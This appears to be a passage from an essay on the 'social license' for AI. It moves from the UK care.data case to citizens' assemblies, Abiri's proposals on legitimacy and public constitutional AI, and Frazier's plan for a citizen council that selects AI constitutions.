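Carter and colleagues think care.data lacked a social license for three reasons. The program gave people too few signs that they could trust it, it disturbed their expectation that what they told their doctor would stay private, and it left them unsure whether a program with economic growth among its stated aims served the public. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after the program had run into trouble, and a single case can't show which reason mattered most.

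Carter and colleagues draw on earlier research which found that people who join medical studies rarely rely on the details of consent forms, and instead treat the forms as "symbolic tokens" that the process is trustworthy. They doubt that the details missing from the leaflet caused the failure, but see the omissions as evidence of how poorly the planners understood public trust. If people also treat AI system cards as tokens of trustworthiness, a developer could win acceptance with a document that hardly anyone had checked.

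The idea of a social license in medicine is older than its use in mining. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* traces it to Everett Hughes, a sociologist who wrote in the 1950s about the approval society gives certain professions to do their work. The approval patients had given their doctors didn't automatically extend to a national database.

The program was also unusually easy to stop. Every record had to pass through a doctor's practice, each patient could opt out, and ministers had to answer for the program in Parliament. A developer that trains a model on text from the internet does not need doctors to cooperate. The case is therefore a better guide to what might happen if a hospital gave its records to an AI company than to public control of AI models in general.

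### Asking the public directly

Since no village can speak for everyone an AI model affects, several writers have proposed other ways to consult people. In an early proposal, *Why Talking About Ethics Is Not Enough*, de Oliveira and Ruiz (2021) wanted financial technology companies to form an association that would create a social license for their use of AI. The companies would involve customers and others in writing the association's code of ethics. But Vanclay's objection that companies can't grant themselves a social license applies here. More recent proposals give the public a larger role.

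| Proposal | Who is asked? | What does the answer bind? | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local citizens' assembly | A few dozen residents, chosen by lot | Nothing, unless the council adopts it | Yes, in Snohomish County in 2026 |
| AI rules made by institutions people already recognize | Citizens, through legislatures, agencies and similar bodies | Whoever the rules cover | No trial as a package |
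| Representative AI governance | Samples of the public, in person and online | Nothing by itself | In part |
| A public AI constitution | The people of a country or region | The training of all frontier models used there | No |
| A council that picks AI constitutions | 100 citizens, chosen by lot | Models that developers sell to the US government | No |

Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked residents how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that organizers mailed invitations to thousands of residents and chose a representative group of 29 from those who replied. The members met over three weekends and received $500 each. They questioned experts, argued in small groups, and passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% of the vote. They wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when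 they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a new board to oversee the county's systems.

Members who started far apart agreed on much, but not on jobs. A recommendation that the county shouldn't use AI to replace whole departments or types of job got 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, one short of passing. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* lists 40 residents at the start, so some may have dropped out.

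The assembly had little power. The county council had voted 3–1 to hold it but promised only to consider its advice. Hillary Moralez, a member who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", came to accept that this was not an option. Members were surprised to learn how many AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centers and wrote their own recommendations, which went into an appendix. In July the council recognized the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*).

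Larger citizen panels have had similar limits. About 150 randomly chosen Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy after three months of discussions that covered AI among many other subjects. The Commission will use them to inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Inviting everyone to comment can achieve even less. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for public comments on AI and finds that none made much effort to reach a diverse public and that officials did little to respond to the comments.

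*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) goes further and treats an assembly as a way for people to consent collectively to the use of their data, instead of each clicking through terms alone. An assembly that studies a proposal for several weekends is better informed than someone who clicks "I agree." But its members are drawn from those who accepted the invitation, and nobody elected them. They probably cannot consent for neighbors who never heard of the meeting, unless a law gives them that authority.

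In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri puts more weight on authority. He separates alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the right goals safely, from legitimacy, which concerns whether people accept that those in charge have the right to set the goals. A perfectly safe system could still lack legitimacy. Abiri wants institutions that people already recognize to make the rules, in language people can follow, and he wants anyone affected by a decision to have a real chance to challenge it.

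A right to challenge decisions would help someone whose bank had used AI to refuse her a loan, but not the victims of a catastrophe, who can't appeal afterwards. Abiri also warns that companies and officials can stage consultations that change nothing. He cites a study in China in which people saw policies, even censorship, as more legitimate merely because they took the form of law, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. This suggests that orderly procedures can raise acceptance whether or not they give people any power.

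Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to work out how to apply them. As evidence that this builds trust, he writes that new forms of public participation helped raise trust among Taiwan's citizens from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But a different party took power in that period, and by 2020 Taiwan was handling the start of the pandemic unusually well, so participation may explain little of the rise. Rose works for IBM and used to work for Meta, where he helped set up public consultations with Stanford University. He expects participation to ease anxiety and "boost adoption", which is roughly what mining managers wanted from a social license.

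The most ambitious plan builds on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a company has no authority to write such principles for everyone. Under his plan, the public would first learn about AI and suggest ideas, a smaller group would draft the constitution in private, and the public would then ratify it, perhaps by referendum. Developers would be required, or given strong incentives, to train every frontier model used in the country or region on this constitution. Special courts would hear complaints, and their rulings would guide the training of later models.

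Abiri calls the plan a thought experiment and assumes that the training method works as its developers claim. He acknowledges that developers may not want to adapt their models to each country, that small countries may be unable to force them to, and that American courts might treat a required constitution as compelled speech. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to ignore its principles. But the plan would bind developers, which none of the trials has done.

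*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a version that would be easier to start. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions from drafts by developers, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore all three, but then it couldn't sell its models to the federal government under contracts that required one.

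That is a real incentive, and it avoids some of the legal problems because no developer has to take part. But it doesn't affect a company that can do without federal customers, or a foreign one that wouldn't have them anyway. A constitution also governs how a model behaves, not whether anyone should build it. Frazier asks the council for three constitutions but doesn't explain what would happen if its members didn't want any.
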